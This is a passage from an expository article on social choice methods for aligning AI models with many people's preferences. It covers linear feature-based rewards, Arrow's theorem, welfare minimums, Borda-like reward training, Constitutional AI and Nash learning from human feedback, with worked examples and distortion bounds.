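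### Do preferences over features restrict the domain enough?

In the linear social choice model of Ge and colleagues, people rank responses by weighted sums of the responses' features, which excludes many rankings. For example, if there is only one feature and three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2, people can rank them only from lowest to highest or from highest to lowest, so majority rule can't cycle.

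With two features, a rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions again has a dictator, for the same reason as with sites on a map. The linear model is still useful for scoring responses nobody has compared.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that gives up IIA. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The ranking always respects unanimity, and it matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express one. The rule requires that some linear reward agree with every unanimous preference, which is guaranteed if each person's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

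*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops this assumption by adding a correction to each response's linear reward. In the example with one feature, a weight of 1 gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a correction of 1.001 puts the middle response first. Corrections can make the rewards satisfy all unanimous preferences and all majority preferences that remain after the method breaks any cycles. But a new response has no correction, so developers can deploy only the linear part. The method therefore also penalises the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong.

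The researchers tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements. They used samples of 500 groups:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear reward model | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| New method, linear part only | 0.44% | 1.72% |

They had fitted the models to these same comparisons, and each response had 768 features. The test therefore shows that a linear reward can represent nearly all of these preferences, but not that it would predict new ones.

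Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated linear preferences from people's recorded choices in four domains. In kidney allocation and food distribution, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, so they would rank the options in much the same way. In trolley problems and choices between chatbot responses, they also disagreed about which features were good. Preferences over chatbot responses therefore seem to be among those where similarity between people helps least in getting around Arrow's theorem.

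### Why can't single comparisons measure welfare?

We could instead try to learn how strongly people feel. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model and η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If η is 10, a rater picks the better response 73 percent of the time when the difference is 0.1, and almost always when it is 1.

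Now consider these raters:

| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1 | 0 |
| 68% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.07 |

A and B each win about half of the comparisons, although A's average utility is more than four times as high. The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its members are far less than ten times as likely to choose their preferred response. If we swapped the labels A and B, the data would look the same, so no number of such comparisons can show which response is better on average.

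Asking each person for a second answer can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose A and B each win half the time, either because everyone is indifferent or because two equal groups have strong and opposite preferences. If we ask each person the same question twice, and chance affects the two answers independently, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences almost never will. In practice, the second question would usually be about another pair. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

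This information also allows aims other than the highest average. Suppose one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who dislikes polarising responses may prefer the first. The two cases can't be distinguished by single comparisons. Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources of information. Asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two reveals essentially everything about the distribution, under suitable assumptions. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel, and a website can record it without asking them anything extra.

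These methods still need a way to compare utilities between people. A careful reader may take longer to choose than an impulsive one, yet care more about the result. Unless consistency or speed means roughly the same thing for different people, each person's utilities remain on a separate scale, and Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies.

### Limits on harm

If developers can estimate each person's preferences, they can also limit how much the system harms anyone. Suppose half of a system's choices are between a longer and a shorter response, and half are between a friendlier and a plainer one. Ann values the longer response 8 units more than the shorter one and the friendlier response 4 units more than the plainer one. Bob values the longer response 4 units less than the shorter one and the friendlier response 2 units more than the plainer one. The table shows each person's average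 gain compared with a system that tosses a coin each time. In all three cases, the system always chooses the friendlier response.

| Method | Chance of the longer response | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | 75% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such problems have a simple structure when utilities are linear. They define a model's impact as the average change its choices make to each feature, compared with choosing by coin toss. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these changes, so a minimum level of welfare for Bob is a linear constraint. The possible impacts form a convex set, and the designer can find the best point in it with standard linear optimisation. For every point strictly inside the set, there is a model that produces it.

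Maximising the total requires comparisons between people, but setting a minimum of zero doesn't, because doubling all of Bob's numbers wouldn't change which models leave him worse off than a coin toss.

Random dictatorship gives Ann and Bob no reason to lie about their preferences, and a single model that varies its responses can reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as we like. But random dictatorship can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. This happens when a few people have a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way.

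The researchers applied these methods to the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Maximising total welfare, standard reward-based training and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. The researchers calculated these results from recorded choices, using 15 features, and did not test a deployed chatbot. If the features leave out something people care about, the guaranteed minimum does not cover it.

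### When is a Borda-like ranking good enough?

Developers who relax IIA still have to choose a rule, as an example with 23 raters from Conitzer and colleagues shows:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

The Borda count puts C first, Ranked Pairs puts B first, and a runoff that eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes puts A first.

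Standard reward-based training tends to follow the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that this favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That seems reasonable for tone or layout, where a compromise does little harm, though it may make responses bland. The case for the Borda count is also stronger if the compared responses cover the real options evenly and raters have no stake in the result. It is weaker for refusals, where a small group may have much more to lose than everyone else.

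Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a setting in which standard training gives raters no reason to lie. If training and use involve the same mix of paired responses, the trained model has the same average impact as asking a random rater to decide each case. If raters also never choose by mistake, none of them can gain by misreporting. This is consistent with the earlier point that raters can manipulate a Borda count, because the model in this setting chooses between two given responses with the fitted probabilities. Chatbot training usually pushes the model towards the responses with the highest rewards, so the order of those rewards matters more.

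### A fixed list of responses or principles

A developer can sometimes fix the alternatives in advance. For a certain kind of risky request, the options might be to refuse, answer in general terms or answer in full. If the list is fixed, no option can drop out and reverse the result of a Borda count. These three options run from restrictive to permissive, so people may have single-peaked preferences, in which case the median favourite wins. Preferences aren't single-peaked in this order if some people rank the general answer last. Whoever writes the list also has some control over the result.

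An AI can instead follow a fixed list of written principles, which act as the "voters", while the possible responses remain open-ended. In Constitutional AI, developers write the principles and a language model applies them. The model first revises responses to fit principles drawn from the list one at a time. It then compares pairs of responses using some of the principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model. Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so the system still has to combine different criteria.

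Hollender and Kraiczy want the reward to be higher for a response that is better on every principle, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data. Their guarantee for linear rewards covers such responses but requires evenly spread comparisons, so they suggest choosing or reweighting the comparisons to make the spread more even. The guarantee does not show how well this would work for an actual list of principles.

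People can also disagree about which principles belong on the list. The 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI says its principles were chosen "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes, as quoted by Conitzer and colleagues. A 2024 paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, instead used input from the public. Public input gives more people a say, but someone still has to combine their suggestions into one list.

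### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the game behind maximal lotteries to whole models. Two models answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the response that more people prefer, with the aim of finding a model that no other model beats on average. For one prompt with a short list of possible responses, and no limit on how far training can change the model, the result is the maximal lottery. In the example with 23 raters, the model would give B 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. For open-ended text, developers can approximate the solution by having the model compete against responses from its earlier versions.

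Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove how much average utility different methods can lose. They divide the best average utility any allowed model could achieve by the average utility of the trained model, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. These bounds assume unlimited data and the model of noisy choices described above:

| Method | No limit on changes to the model | Model must stay close to the original |
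|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| Reward-based training | at least about η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially with η |

The figures with "about" are approximations for large η. The exact bound for Nash learning is (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½). If raters would choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99 percent of cases, η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so the model achieves at least 43 percent of the best average utility. If η is 10, this share falls to 20 percent. More consistent raters weaken the guarantee because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another, and a rater who always picks the better response reveals only a ranking.

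The proof is short. A Nash-trained model wins at least half the time, on average, against any allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility. For each rater, the probability of preferring x to y exceeds one half by at most

(η/4) u(x) − (σ(η) − ½) u(y).

The average of this over raters and over the two models' responses can't be negative. So η/4 times the trained model's average utility is at least (σ(η) − ½) times the best model's, which gives the bound.

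No method can guarantee a better ratio if each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, for the same reason as in the example where A and B each won half the time. If raters make more comparisons, the limit still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that would lose a majority vote against each of the others.

Reward-based training can do much worse when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Suppose η is 10 and there are three responses:

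| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that raters nearly always compare A and B with C, and hardly ever with each other. C almost always wins, but B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C only about 2.2 times, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model hardly ever produces C, training can only shift it between A and B. The model moves to B, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than A's.

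This example is extreme, since it requires C to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the original model itself. But they show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee however unevenly developers sample the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

The guarantee concerns average utility, so Nash learning, like a maximal lottery, can still ignore a large minority every time. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect it, however close they are to the original. They also report that several recent training methods are based on the same kind of game.

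### The routes compared

| Route | Data needed | What it gives up | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | A few choices from each user | One answer for everyone | Existing training methods | Can't settle shared decisions, and may reinforce users' views |
| Linear preferences | Features that capture what people care about | Unrestricted domain, and still IIA | Proofs, and a fit to recorded rankings | Errors when the features are incomplete |
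| Richer questions | Two answers per person, best-of-three choices or response times | The restriction to rankings | Proofs under modelling assumptions | More data, and a way to compare people |
| Limits on harm | Each person's estimated preferences and the expected mix of requests | The restriction to rankings | Proofs, and calculations from recorded choices | Lower average welfare |
| Borda-like reward training | Single comparisons | IIA | Common practice, with proofs about its worst cases | Results depend on which responses raters compare |
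| Fixed list of responses | Rankings of a short list | Consistency if the list changes | Proofs | Power for whoever writes the list |
| Written principles | A list of principles and a model to apply them | Depends on how the system combines them | A published training method, and proofs for idealised data | Disagreement about the list and about conflicts within it |
| Nash learning | The share of people who prefer each response in a pair | Social ordering and a single fixed answer | Proofs, and several training methods | No protection for minorities |
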